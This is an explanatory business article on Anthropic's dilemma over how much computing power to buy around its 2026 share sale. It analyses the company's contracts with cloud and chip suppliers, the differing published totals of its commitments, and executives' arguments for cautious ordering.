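# Amodei's "deepest business dilemma": how much computing power Anthropic should buy

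## What Amodei said at JPMorgan, and the background to it

Anthropic is an American company that builds large AI models and sells access to them under the name Claude. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it about five years ago, and one of them, Dario Amodei, runs it. The company spends much of its money on compute, the computing power needed to build AI models and run them for customers. This power comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Anthropic has to order most of its compute a year or more before it can use it, when nobody yet knows how much customers will want.

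In November 2026, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei told a briefing at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan that sourcing computing power was "the deepest business dilemma" the company faces. This dilemma is about money, specifically how much capacity to order and what happens if the order is wrong. He described a broader problem on the first day of trading, when he called the pull between safety and faster AI one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company", according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026).

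### The occasion

On Friday 13 November Amodei held a livestreamed conversation with Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Terms Undecided; Bloomberg Reports Amodei-Dimon Livestream* (2026), Bloomberg had reported earlier that week that the conversation was planned for around lunchtime in New York. Dobler (2026), in *Amodei zu Dimon*, an article for the German site Dr. Web, reports that Amodei told Dimon the share sale should promise less than it delivers. The briefing at headquarters may have been this conversation. It may also have been a separate meeting, since companies spend the days before a share sale visiting groups of investors, often with a bank as host. The main difference is that a livestream would have put the remark in front of small savers as well as fund managers.

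JPMorgan, the host, had an interest in the talk going well, so it was not the likeliest source of hostile questions. The Miami Herald, citing CNBC, lists it with Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs as a lead underwriter of Anthropic's IPO, one of the banks that organise the share sale and find the buyers. The Next Web's *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO* gives it a lesser role than the other two. Either way, the bank earns fees from the sale. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that JPMorgan was coordinating the promotion and allocation of shares to ordinary US investors, for whom Anthropic had considered setting aside roughly 15% to 20% of the offering. JPMorgan also uses Claude in its own business.

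Amodei had described the dilemma before Anthropic filed for a share sale, which suggests that his remark at JPMorgan was more than legal caution or the underpromising he had recommended to Dimon. In December 2025 he spoke of a "real dilemma" over data-centre spending, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). By February he was saying that buying too much could bankrupt the company, according to Fortune (2026). Only the word "deepest" was new at JPMorgan. The filing did give him a reason to sound careful, because US law penalises companies that hide known risks from buyers of their shares, but Anthropic had already given 93 pages of it to risk factors, by Huamani's count.

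He came back to the subject on 19 November, the first day of trading, in an interview with CNBC. His remark has circulated as a one-line paraphrase, from an X account that relays market headlines, that it is hard to predict how much compute the company needs to use. The line is ambiguous, because "need" could refer to what customers will ask for or to what Anthropic's own researchers will want. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026) reproduced the paraphrase and concluded that buyers in the AI building boom cannot give suppliers a clear view of future demand. That seems too strong, because a supplier with a signed contract knows what the customer owes even if the customer doubts its own forecasts, and the supplier's worry is whether the customer will be able to pay.

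### The share sale

Anthropic began the process of going public on 1 June 2026, according to the Miami Herald, by submitting a confidential draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator. A prospectus, called an S-1 in the United States after its form number, is the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. It sets out the company's accounts, its main contracts and the risks it sees. In a short statement announcing the submission, Anthropic left the number of shares and the price open, and said it would have the option to go public once the regulator finished its review.

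The public version followed on 26 October, the day *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) came out. Anthropic amended it on 2 November, still without a price. On 10 November it set a range of $70 to $78 a share, which valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion, according to *Anthropic to seek $1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO* (Morrow and Gold, 2026). The final price was $83, above the range. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November under the ticker ANT. Early indications were about 20% above the sale price, and the company ended the day worth $1.75 trillion. Huamani describes the sale as the biggest public stock offering ever. The banks shared about $550 million in fees, according to a post that 24/7 Wall St. carried.

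It is less clear how much money the sale raised, but about $68 billion is a better estimate than the $100 billion in some headlines. Press reports put the number of shares on offer at about 825 million, a little under 5% of the company. Those shares would raise between $58 billion and $64 billion at $70 to $78 each, and about $68 billion at the final price of $83. Raising $100 billion at $83 would have taken 1.2 billion shares, almost 50% more than reported. Banks in such sales commonly have an option to sell up to 15% more shares than the stated number, but that would bring the total only to about $79 billion.

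Anthropic's amended filing lists $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, EconoTimes reported. Even $100 billion would cover only a small part of that, and a record share sale would cover perhaps a twelfth. Most of the rest will have to come from customers, or from lenders who expect to be repaid out of customer revenue.

### Compute, contracts and revenue

AI companies use compute to train models and to run them. During training, thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens every time someone asks Claude a question or has it write software. Training costs money before the model earns any, and the company largely chooses how much of it to do. The amount of inference depends on customers, so if they double their use, the company needs roughly twice the capacity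 to serve them, unless its engineers find ways to get more answers out of each chip.

Many chips can be used for either research or serving customers, which makes the planning problem easier but doesn't remove it. A company short of capacity can move chips from its researchers to its customers, but this slows work on its next model. A company with too much can give the spare chips to its researchers, who will find a use for them, but it still has to pay for those chips without any customer revenue from them.

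The industry measures data centres in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts of electrical power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Power is a convenient measure because chips vary by maker and year, while the electricity supply limits how many of them a site can run. In June 2026, a group that included the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone and the chip designer Broadcom set out to raise about $35 billion to give Anthropic more than one gigawatt, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026). That figure is for one project and is not a market price, but it gives the order of magnitude of the cost.

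Adding a gigawatt of computing power means finding a site, securing electricity, putting up buildings and waiting for chips that other companies also want. The lead time, from ordering capacity to being able to use it, is one to two years for building and reserving a data centre, according to Fortune. Some capacity is available sooner from owners with spare chips, but it costs more. Anthropic buys this short-term compute when demand exceeds its long-term supply. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the November filing, puts the amount at $5.0 billion in a single quarter. So when Anthropic runs short, it can sometimes keep serving customers at a lower margin instead of turning them away.

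To get capacity built, a buyer usually has to sign a purchase commitment, a contract to pay for future capacity, often whether or not the buyer uses it. The builder wants this because it has to borrow, and its lenders want to know who will be paying rent in three years. The buyer therefore takes on a debt based on a forecast of its needs. The terms vary, though, which a headline total can hide. Cape Fear Advisors noted that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on the other side's financing, facilities or approvals, or carry termination rights.

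AI companies often state their revenue in annualised form. Annualised revenue, or the run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, such as a month's revenue times twelve or a quarter's times four. For a fast-growing company, this figure is far higher than its revenue in any year so far. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic announced a run rate of $14 billion in February 2026. Its revenue for all of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026).

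The distinction matters because revenue has grown so quickly since then. PYMNTS also reports revenue of $11.5 billion in a single quarter, and EconoTimes gives $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. The $11.5 billion quarter must be the second, which leaves about $4.8 billion for the first, so revenue more than doubled from one quarter to the next. Four times the second quarter's revenue gives an annual run rate of $46 billion, which is too low if growth continues and too high if customers leave. Anyone comparing Anthropic's commitments with its revenue has to specify which revenue figure they are using, because the choice can change the result by a factor of several.

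Growth at that speed also makes it difficult to order computing power ahead. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO*, Amodei calls the range of possible future revenues a "cone of uncertainty", since the range widens the further ahead one has to plan. For example, a hypothetical company might have annualised revenue of $50 billion and expect it to grow to between two and four times its size each year. In one year, its revenue would be between $100 billion and $200 billion, so the top of the range would be twice the bottom. In two years, it would be between $200 billion and $800 billion, and the top would be four times the bottom. The range widens because the same uncertainty about the growth rate compounds, even if the company is no worse at forecasting.

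Suppose that every dollar of revenue requires 50 cents of compute, and that the company has to order its compute two years ahead. If it orders for the top of the range, it commits to pay $400 billion a year, and if demand turns out to be at the bottom, it will owe twice its revenue. If it orders for the bottom, its bill is a manageable $100 billion, but if demand turns out to be at the top, it will be able to serve only a quarter of the customers who want to buy. The rest will go to competitors, and some will stay there. A shorter lead time would reduce these risks, as would contracts that the company could cancel cheaply.

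Anthropic has to decide how much computing power to buy a year or more before it knows how much revenue it will have to pay for it. It will lose customers and fall behind in research if it buys too little, but it may not survive the payments if it buys too much.

Amodei has argued for buying cautiously, which means ordering less computing power than demand might require and accepting the risk of running short. Some think Anthropic should buy more. In February 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* raised the question of whether Anthropic was underinvesting, given how soon Amodei expects very powerful AI to arrive. Other critics think the contracts Anthropic has already signed show that it has bought too much.

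## What Anthropic has contracted to buy, and from whom

By mid-November 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on compute. That total comes from the prospectus amendment of 10 November and is up from $895.4 billion a week earlier. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. About half the money falls due after 2030, far beyond the lead time behind Amodei's dilemma, so Anthropic is also betting that in the 2030s and 2040s it will still want this capacity, or at least be able to pay for it.

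### The main contracts

Most of the terms below come from journalists' and analysts' reports on Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus of 26 October, and its amendments. The gigawatt figures are less precise because they come from accounts of the deals from earlier in the year, and some are maximums.

| Supplier | Chips | Size | Start and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
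| Amazon (cloud) | Trainium | At least $110.0 billion; up to 5 GW | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft (cloud) | GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Signed May to October 2026; runs into 2029 |
| Anthropic Direct, chiefly chips leased through Broadcom | TPUs | $125.2 billion of rent, before interest; about 3.5 GW | Deliveries from 2027; five-year leases |
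| Google and other providers, later capacity | TPUs | Estimated at $125 billion to $150 billion | Deliveries from 2028 to 2031 |

Most AI companies use chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the largest maker. Google developed TPUs and Amazon developed Trainium as alternatives for their own data centres.

The three cloud figures are minimums, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) spreads them evenly over the life of each contract, which gives about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. The total is roughly $34 billion a year. Actual payments will probably start lower and climb, because Anthropic pays only as each supplier delivers working capacity.

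The SpaceX figure, by contrast, is a maximum. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that spending will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, more than the combined annual average for the three clouds. The SpaceX contract will then be Anthropic's largest monthly bill but its least binding commitment, because from early 2027 either side can end it by giving 90 days' notice.

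This relationship grew very quickly. SpaceX's own prospectus recorded a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. By September the ceiling was $84.5 billion, as Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reported from a draft of Anthropic's prospectus. A month later it was $120.5 billion. (Reports call the supplier SpaceX, SpaceXAI or xAI. It is Elon Musk's company in each case.)

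SpaceX may also have supplied most of the $5.0 billion of short-term compute that Anthropic bought in the third quarter. Anthropic has not named the seller, but SpaceX reported $5,028 million of revenue that quarter from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. The two figures are so close that they are probably related, though Cape Fear Advisors, which compared them, declined to treat them as the same money.

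Anthropic rents some of Google's TPUs through Google's cloud and leases others as equipment through Broadcom. inter.capital's *meet the father of claude* puts the Broadcom supply at about 3.5 GW between 2027 and 2031, while Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives 5 GW for Google and Broadcom together. The 3.5 GW is probably part of the 5 GW, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

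The $125.2 billion is probably rent for chips rather than buildings. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, an article for Fortune, describes it as five years of rent under Anthropic Direct, the programme to lease data centres that partners set up for the company. But Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, gives five years as the length of the Broadcom equipment leases, whereas some of the terms for power and buildings run for 20 years. Prior (2026), in *Anthropic's $895 Billion Compute Gamble Casts Shadow Over Imminent $100 Billion IPO*, also puts about $125 billion under Broadcom. The figure for Broadcom-related leases in the September draft was higher, at $161.2 billion. Forlini's figure leaves out interest, which could explain much of the $36 billion gap.

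Anthropic also has several smaller suppliers. Nscale and Lambda, which rent out AI chips, together account for up to $86 billion in the October draft described by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The chipmaker AMD expects to supply more than $20 billion of capacity and has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock. CoreWeave, another chip-rental company, has a deal reportedly worth $6.8 billion. Much of this is provisional. According to Cape Fear Advisors, $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility, and Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing.

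ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), summarising The Information, puts the computing capacity in the deals Anthropic has signed since October 2025 at 14.8 GW, on top of the one or two gigawatts it had reserved before then. In an earlier issue of his newsletter, Parekh shows Anthropic's capacity rising from 1.4 GW in 2025 to 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. If the sites open on time, that will be about an elevenfold increase in three years.

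The suppliers' prices are hard to compare by dollars per gigawatt. Amazon's contract comes out at $22 billion a gigawatt and the Broadcom leases at about $36 billion. But the Amazon figure is the least Anthropic can spend divided by the most Amazon might deliver, and it covers ten years of service in a running data centre, while the Broadcom figure covers five years of chip rent.

### Why the published totals differ

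From September to November, press reports put Anthropic's total commitments at between $517 billion and about $1.05 trillion. The figures vary partly because the reports counted different commitments and partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts. Its minimum commitment to Google rose from $111.1 billion in the September draft to $114.5 billion in October and $121.3 billion in November, and its minimum commitment to Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion.

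The $518 billion figure comes from the confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. Reuters' report, which KSL ran as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, described it as spending with six partners over a decade. Almazora lists the parts: Google at $111.1 billion, Amazon at $110 billion, Microsoft at $31.4 billion, the Broadcom-related leases at $161.2 billion, SpaceX at up to $84.5 billion and AMD at just over $20 billion. These add up to $518 billion, so the total counts the leases once and assumes that Anthropic will spend the full SpaceX ceiling. Almazora adds that Anthropic owes about 80% of the money whether or not it uses the capacity. That estimate presumably comes from the Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom amounts, which make up 80% of the total.

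Three weeks earlier, The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* had reached almost the same number, apparently by coincidence. The Information added up the deals since October 2025 itself and did not take its total from the prospectus.

Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion combines $417 billion of deals that start in 2026 and 2027 with the $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity due from 2028 to 2031. She writes that Anthropic signed the $417 billion on 31 December 2025, which is almost certainly a misreading. According to Global Data Center Hub's account of the filing, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments on that date and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started. Together these come to only a quarter of $417 billion. The signing dates also rule it out. Of the four big suppliers, only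 Microsoft had signed by the end of 2025. Anthropic signed with Google in March 2026, with Amazon in April and with SpaceX from May onwards.

The most likely explanation for the $417 billion figure is that Anthropic signed the deals after 31 December and Forlini mistook the balance-sheet date for the signing date. The audited accounts for 2025 close on 31 December, and companies normally attach a note to their accounts about important contracts signed between that date and publication. Forlini may have made the same mistake with Anthropic Direct, whose contracts she dates from around 30 September 2026, the end of a quarter. By 30 June, Anthropic had already signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

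Fortune published another count on the same day. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, including at least $389.9 billion from Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. The $389.9 billion equals the October minimums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft plus the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX. Anthropic could leave the SpaceX contract early and spend much less, so it is wrong to call $389.9 billion a minimum.

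Kahn then gets a total of as much as $750 billion by including leased chips. The extra $275 billion matches the sum of $125.2 billion in five-year rent and $150 billion for later TPUs, the top of the estimate. Parekh had reported $750 billion five days earlier, based on a draft in which up to $150 billion was still under negotiation. Either way, the figure seems to combine firm minimums, a ceiling and an estimate.

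Anthropic calculated the $895.4 billion total itself. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as purchase commitments and leases signed as of and after 30 September 2026. A company adding up its own contracts should count each one once, as a purchase or as a lease, so there is no particular reason to suspect double counting.

Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's measures overlap and that readers cannot simply add them. At 30 June Anthropic reported $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and the $321.4 billion of unstarted leases, and new or amended agreements after that date added about $245 billion. These three amounts come to about $832 billion, which is close to the official total of $895.4 billion but does not confirm it. Adding the $125.2 billion of five-year rent to the official total would clearly be double counting,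 since that total already covers leases.

It is harder to tell whether the official total covers the later TPUs. Anthropic left the estimate for them out of its table of commitments, and Prior adds roughly $150 billion of October agreements to reach about $1.05 trillion. But Anthropic's total includes contracts signed after 30 September, so he may be counting the same deal twice. The most precise total the published figures allow is about $900 billion, with perhaps another $125 billion to $150 billion on top.

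The named contracts don't account for all of it. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, the five-year chip rent, Nscale, Lambda and AMD together come to about $630 billion, including the conditional parts. Some of the remaining $270 billion or so may be for the later TPUs. Much of it is probably for long leases on sites and power, because the named contracts don't explain all the payments due after 2030. If Anthropic spends its cloud minimums evenly, only about $118 billion of them falls after that year, and the SpaceX contracts will have ended. The five-year chip leases will mostly run out in the early 2030s. That leaves a few hundred billion dollars of payments running towards 2045, which fits 20-year leases and little else on the list.

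### Suppliers that are also competitors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, own shares in it, use its models and distribute them to their own customers. They also build AI products that compete with Claude. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", and that they may "gain insight" into its business and use it against the company, as Forlini reports. For example, a supplier that knows how many chips Anthropic wants in 2028 can roughly estimate how much demand Anthropic expects and how large a model it hopes to train.

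A supplier that held capacity back would break a signed contract and hurt itself. Sean calculates that Amazon's $110.0 billion alone equals about 19% of the roughly $578 billion of future business that Amazon's cloud division had under contract at the end of September. Amazon and Google also own roughly a quarter of Anthropic between them, by Prior's estimate, so they have little reason to cut it off.

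The risk seems larger for capacity that Anthropic has not yet contracted. When chips are scarce, Google must choose between giving the next batch to its own Gemini models and selling it to a competitor, and a minimum that Anthropic has already signed doesn't oblige Google to sell it more. Capacity can also arrive late. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was behind schedule. Anthropic can drop any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver and save the money, but it would still lack the chips.

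Some of Anthropic's funding depends on the same suppliers. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March and offered up to $20 billion more through December 2030, subject to conditions including revenue targets. Amazon bought about $5 billion in April and offered up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps that become available as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones. A delay in Amazon's data centres could therefore delay this funding as well as Anthropic's chips.

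Google and Amazon bought non-voting shares in those deals. The prospectus describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by what Anthropic calls "strategic business partners", while a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. The suppliers have influence instead because Anthropic can't easily replace them.

SpaceX competes with Anthropic through xAI, and either company can end their contract with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX wanted its chips back for its own models in the spring of 2027, it could have them within months, and Anthropic would lose the computing capacity it pays the most for each month.

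### Software that moves work between chips

Anthropic's older defence is to avoid depending on any one kind of chip. It runs Claude on four: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. This is difficult because code tuned for one company's chips generally needs substantial rework to run well on another's. Anthropic says its "proprietary orchestration layer", a program that assigns jobs to chips and providers, took "years of significant investment to build".

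The software helps most with cost and interruptions. Some jobs run more cheaply on one chip than on another, so Anthropic can run each job where it costs least. If one provider is late or has an outage, Anthropic can shift some work to another. Anthropic is also in a stronger position to negotiate, because a supplier that raises its prices could lose the next contract to a competitor.

But the software can only move work to chips that are already running and have room. In a general shortage there are no such chips, and in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was paying high prices for whatever it could get at short notice. The software also doesn't reduce what Anthropic owes, so each large minimum Anthropic signs takes away some of the flexibility the software was supposed to provide. If TPUs turned out to be much better value than Trainium, Anthropic could move work from Amazon to Google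 within its existing capacity, but it would still have to pay Amazon at least $110.0 billion by 2036.

Using four kinds of chip gives Anthropic only limited independence, because two of the four come from competitors. Trainium is Amazon's, and TPUs come from Google even when Broadcom supplies them. Nvidia and AMD sell to many data-centre owners, so Anthropic can find their chips in several places.

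### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic Direct is the newer and more expensive response. Under an ordinary cloud contract, Anthropic pays Amazon or Google for computing, and the provider supplies the building, electricity and machines. Under Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and run the site for Anthropic alone, while Anthropic leases the chips. Anthropic still owns very little. Global Data Center Hub points out that it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, a tiny amount compared with its leases.

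The programme took shape over the summer. In June, The Information reported that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases and had discussed financial support from Google to secure them, according to Birmingham Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. In July, the data-centre company TeraWulf disclosed a 20-year lease to Anthropic of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, for delivery in late 2027 and early 2028. In August, the investment group Macquarie and GIC, a Singaporean state fund, agreed to pay for and own a set of new American sites, while Anthropic pays rent and covers local electricity costs, according to Dina (2026), *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*. Anthropic then entered early talks for up to a gigawatt from a developer that Apollo controls. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*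 described the talks as part of a major effort to rely less on cloud providers. The first site under the programme opened in 2026.

The most obvious benefit is that a landlord that doesn't make AI models has no reason to keep the computers for itself. Anthropic also expects "long-term economic advantages" and plans to replace costly short-term compute with its own leased capacity as sites open. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* reports that Anthropic is pressing partners to speed up some $530 billion of leasing deals, because each server that starts running sooner could be very profitable.

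The programme also splits the ordering decision in two. Anthropic commits early to buildings and power connections, which take longest, and puts off the larger spending on chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". It can then decide how many chips to buy and choose whichever are best when the building is ready. This is probably the most useful thing about Anthropic Direct, because Anthropic doesn't have to forecast its needs as far ahead before committing to the biggest part of the bill.

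In exchange for the option, Anthropic takes on long-term fixed costs. Some of the power and data-centre agreements have initial terms of 20 years, with rents that rise annually and payments that Anthropic owes even if it takes nothing. Some sites will run on their own gas-fired power plants, and Anthropic bears the fuel cost with no cap. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one provider's power contract, and promised to cover any rise in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause.

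Suppose Anthropic leases a site for 20 years and fills it with chips on five-year leases. If demand disappoints, it can decline to renew the chip leases after the fifth year, which removes the largest cost. But it still owes 15 years of payments for a building and power supply it doesn't need, unless it can find another tenant. Cloud minimums are also fixed costs, but Google's and Microsoft's end in 2033 and Amazon's in 2036, and the provider is then left with the long-lived building. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic takes on part of that burden.

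It also leaves Anthropic partly dependent on its rivals. According to the prospectus, some cloud providers and chip partners have funded or supported part of the build-out with their own capital or credit. Google could no longer take back the building, but Anthropic would still need Google's chip designs, because many of the chips will be TPUs.

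## The case for buying less than demand might reach

Anthropic's executives describe the company as a cautious buyer of computing power relative to how fast its revenue has grown, even though it has promised to pay about $900 billion.

Amodei set out the argument on 3 December 2025 at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference. Bloomberg Law quotes him on the "uncertainty in how quickly the economic value is going to grow" from AI. Anthropic's own revenue growth added to that uncertainty. According to TechYes' *Anthropic ai bubble warning*, he cited annualised revenue that rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to between $8 billion and $10 billion by the end of 2025.

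Another tenfold year would have brought Anthropic's revenue to $100 billion by the end of 2026. According to TeamDay's *Dario Amodei on AI's 'Cone of Uncertainty' Problem*, Amodei said he would have to be "really dumb" to extrapolate like that, and he predicted between $20 billion and $50 billion. Anthropic had to place its orders for 2027 within this "cone of uncertainty." Revenue was $80 billion by October 2026, according to the research firm Sacra, which was above his range.

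He also thought some rivals were ordering computing power recklessly. In a Fortune profile he asked, "Can you buy so many data centers that you over-leverage yourself?" and added that "some people are trying". Anthropic had signed fewer deals than its competitors, so Amodei had an obvious reason to present that as prudence, and the argument for buying less needs to be sound without relying on his opinion of other companies. Two months later he gave figures for it.

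### Amodei's February arithmetic

Amodei was predicting a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners, perhaps within one or two years. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why someone who believed this would not buy the biggest data centre he could get.

Amodei replied that he was much surer of the technology than of the revenue. Once such systems exist, he said, trillions of dollars in revenue might take one or two years to arrive, or perhaps even five. He compared this with the COVID vaccines, which took about a year and a half to reach everyone. Large companies were adopting Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, faster than they usually adopt new software, but their legal and security departments still had to approve it. He expects AI to spread through the economy faster than any earlier technology, though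 "not infinitely fast".

Anthropic began 2026 with about $10 billion of annualised revenue. If that grew tenfold each year, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A buyer who trusted the trend could order $1 trillion of compute a year, starting then. Amodei counted this as $5 trillion because the payments would run for five years.

If revenue grows fivefold a year instead, it reaches $50 billion after one year and $250 billion after two. (Amodei gave only the growth rate. The $250 billion is calculated from it.) The buyer then owes four times its revenue. If tenfold growth arrives a year late, revenue is $100 billion and the buyer owes ten times its revenue. In both cases the company fails despite very fast sales growth.

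Amodei's best-known line from the interview is less convincing. He said that if he bought $1 trillion of compute and revenue came in at "even $800 billion", "no hedge on earth" could save him from bankruptcy. That is true only if the company planned to spend all its revenue on compute, leaving nothing for salaries. If compute takes half of revenue, a company expecting $1 trillion would order $500 billion of compute a year, which $800 billion of revenue would easily cover but $250 billion would not. So his conclusion holds if revenue is a quarter of the forecast, but any company with a reasonable margin could survive a shortfall of a fifth.

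Amodei said Anthropic had bought for "hundreds of billions, not trillions". It had ordered enough computing power to serve "pretty strong upside worlds" but not another run of tenfold growth, and it accepted that it might have to turn customers away. He conceded that it was spending somewhat less than some competitors, but said the amount mattered less to him than whether a company had worked through the risk. He suggested that some rivals were "YOLOing" and had not "written down the spreadsheet", which The Decoder took as a jab at OpenAI.

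Anthropic has a better reason to buy less than its largest competitors, one that holds even if they aren't being careless. Ma (2026), reporting on the interview in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, noted that Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta as much as $135 billion. Those companies could cover a mistake with revenue from shopping, advertising or ordinary cloud computing. Anthropic has no business besides Claude to cover the cost if demand for Claude disappoints.

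Patel argued that even the slowest version of Amodei's forecast seemed to call for $10 trillion of compute by 2029. Amodei answered that the whole industry was adding an estimated 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, and that this would roughly triple each year, to perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a gigawatt per year, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. He said the industry was therefore building about what his forecast implied, and that no single company had to bet on all of it.

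He also doubted that spending $1 trillion a year on compute would gain a company much more than spending $300 billion. Models tend to improve with the logarithm of the compute used to train them, so each doubling brings a similar gain but costs twice as much as the last. Patel objected that the difference would matter if a competitor spent the $1 trillion. Amodei conceded there would be "some gain", but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first.

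### How Anthropic plans its orders

In Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), a podcast interview released on 13 May, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, put the dilemma even more starkly than Amodei: "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business." Rao said he spends 30% to 40% of his time on compute, according to the transcript in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

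Rao explained the cone by pointing to weekly growth. Small changes in a weekly or monthly rate compound into very different totals, and Amodei's example shows how small those changes can be. Growing tenfold in a year takes weekly growth of about 4.5%, and growing fivefold takes about 3.1%. The difference of 1.4 percentage points could easily pass for noise in any single week, but after two years it separates revenue of $1 trillion from revenue of $250 billion.

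Anthropic plans around several scenarios over one to two years rather than a single forecast. It models demand by customer and product, adds the compute it thinks it needs to stay at the frontier, and works out what it would have to order now. Rao said the company revises its view whenever something important changes, because a forecast can be wrong within a month. He admitted that he had been a poor forecaster himself. When he joined in 2024, annualised revenue was about $250 million and the plan was to reach $1 billion, and he asked which year that target was for. He said Amodei had consistently predicted revenue better than he had.

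Anthropic's compute needs also depend on its internal use, as well as on customer demand. It keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even when this makes it harder to serve customers. It reserves more for its own employees, and Rao estimated that this internal share could support billions of dollars of revenue if sold. In a shortage, Anthropic could therefore release some capacity to customers, but it has decided in advance not to release all of it.

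In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $30 billion. Rao said the company had not added much new compute in those months, because deliveries follow a schedule it may have set a year earlier. It served much of the growth by using its existing chips more efficiently. This is one of the better arguments for ordering on the low side, because engineers can get more out of scarce capacity but can't reduce a minimum payment. Efficiency gains have limits, though, and Claude's users ran into them in 2026.

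Rao wanted Anthropic to "range towards the top end of these outcomes", which sounds bolder than what Amodei said in February. The two statements are compatible, since an order near the top of the range could still be too small for tenfold growth. But Rao was speaking just after revenue had tripled in a quarter, and the change in emphasis suggests that the size of order Anthropic considers cautious grows with its latest results.

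A summary of the Invest Like the Best episode, *The Cone of Uncertainty* (2026), lists three developments that Rao thought could leave Anthropic at the bottom of the range. Large companies might stop expanding their use of AI, models might stop improving with more compute, or Anthropic might lose its place at the frontier. Suppliers could find other buyers for their chips if Anthropic lost customers to OpenAI, but not if businesses in general lost interest in AI.

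The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, said colleagues had predicted a slowdown in growth every year and had been wrong every time, but that this did not guarantee growth would continue. Even if the models keep improving, she thinks companies may be slow to adopt them for "human reasons", such as slow purchasing departments and uncertainty about what to use them for.

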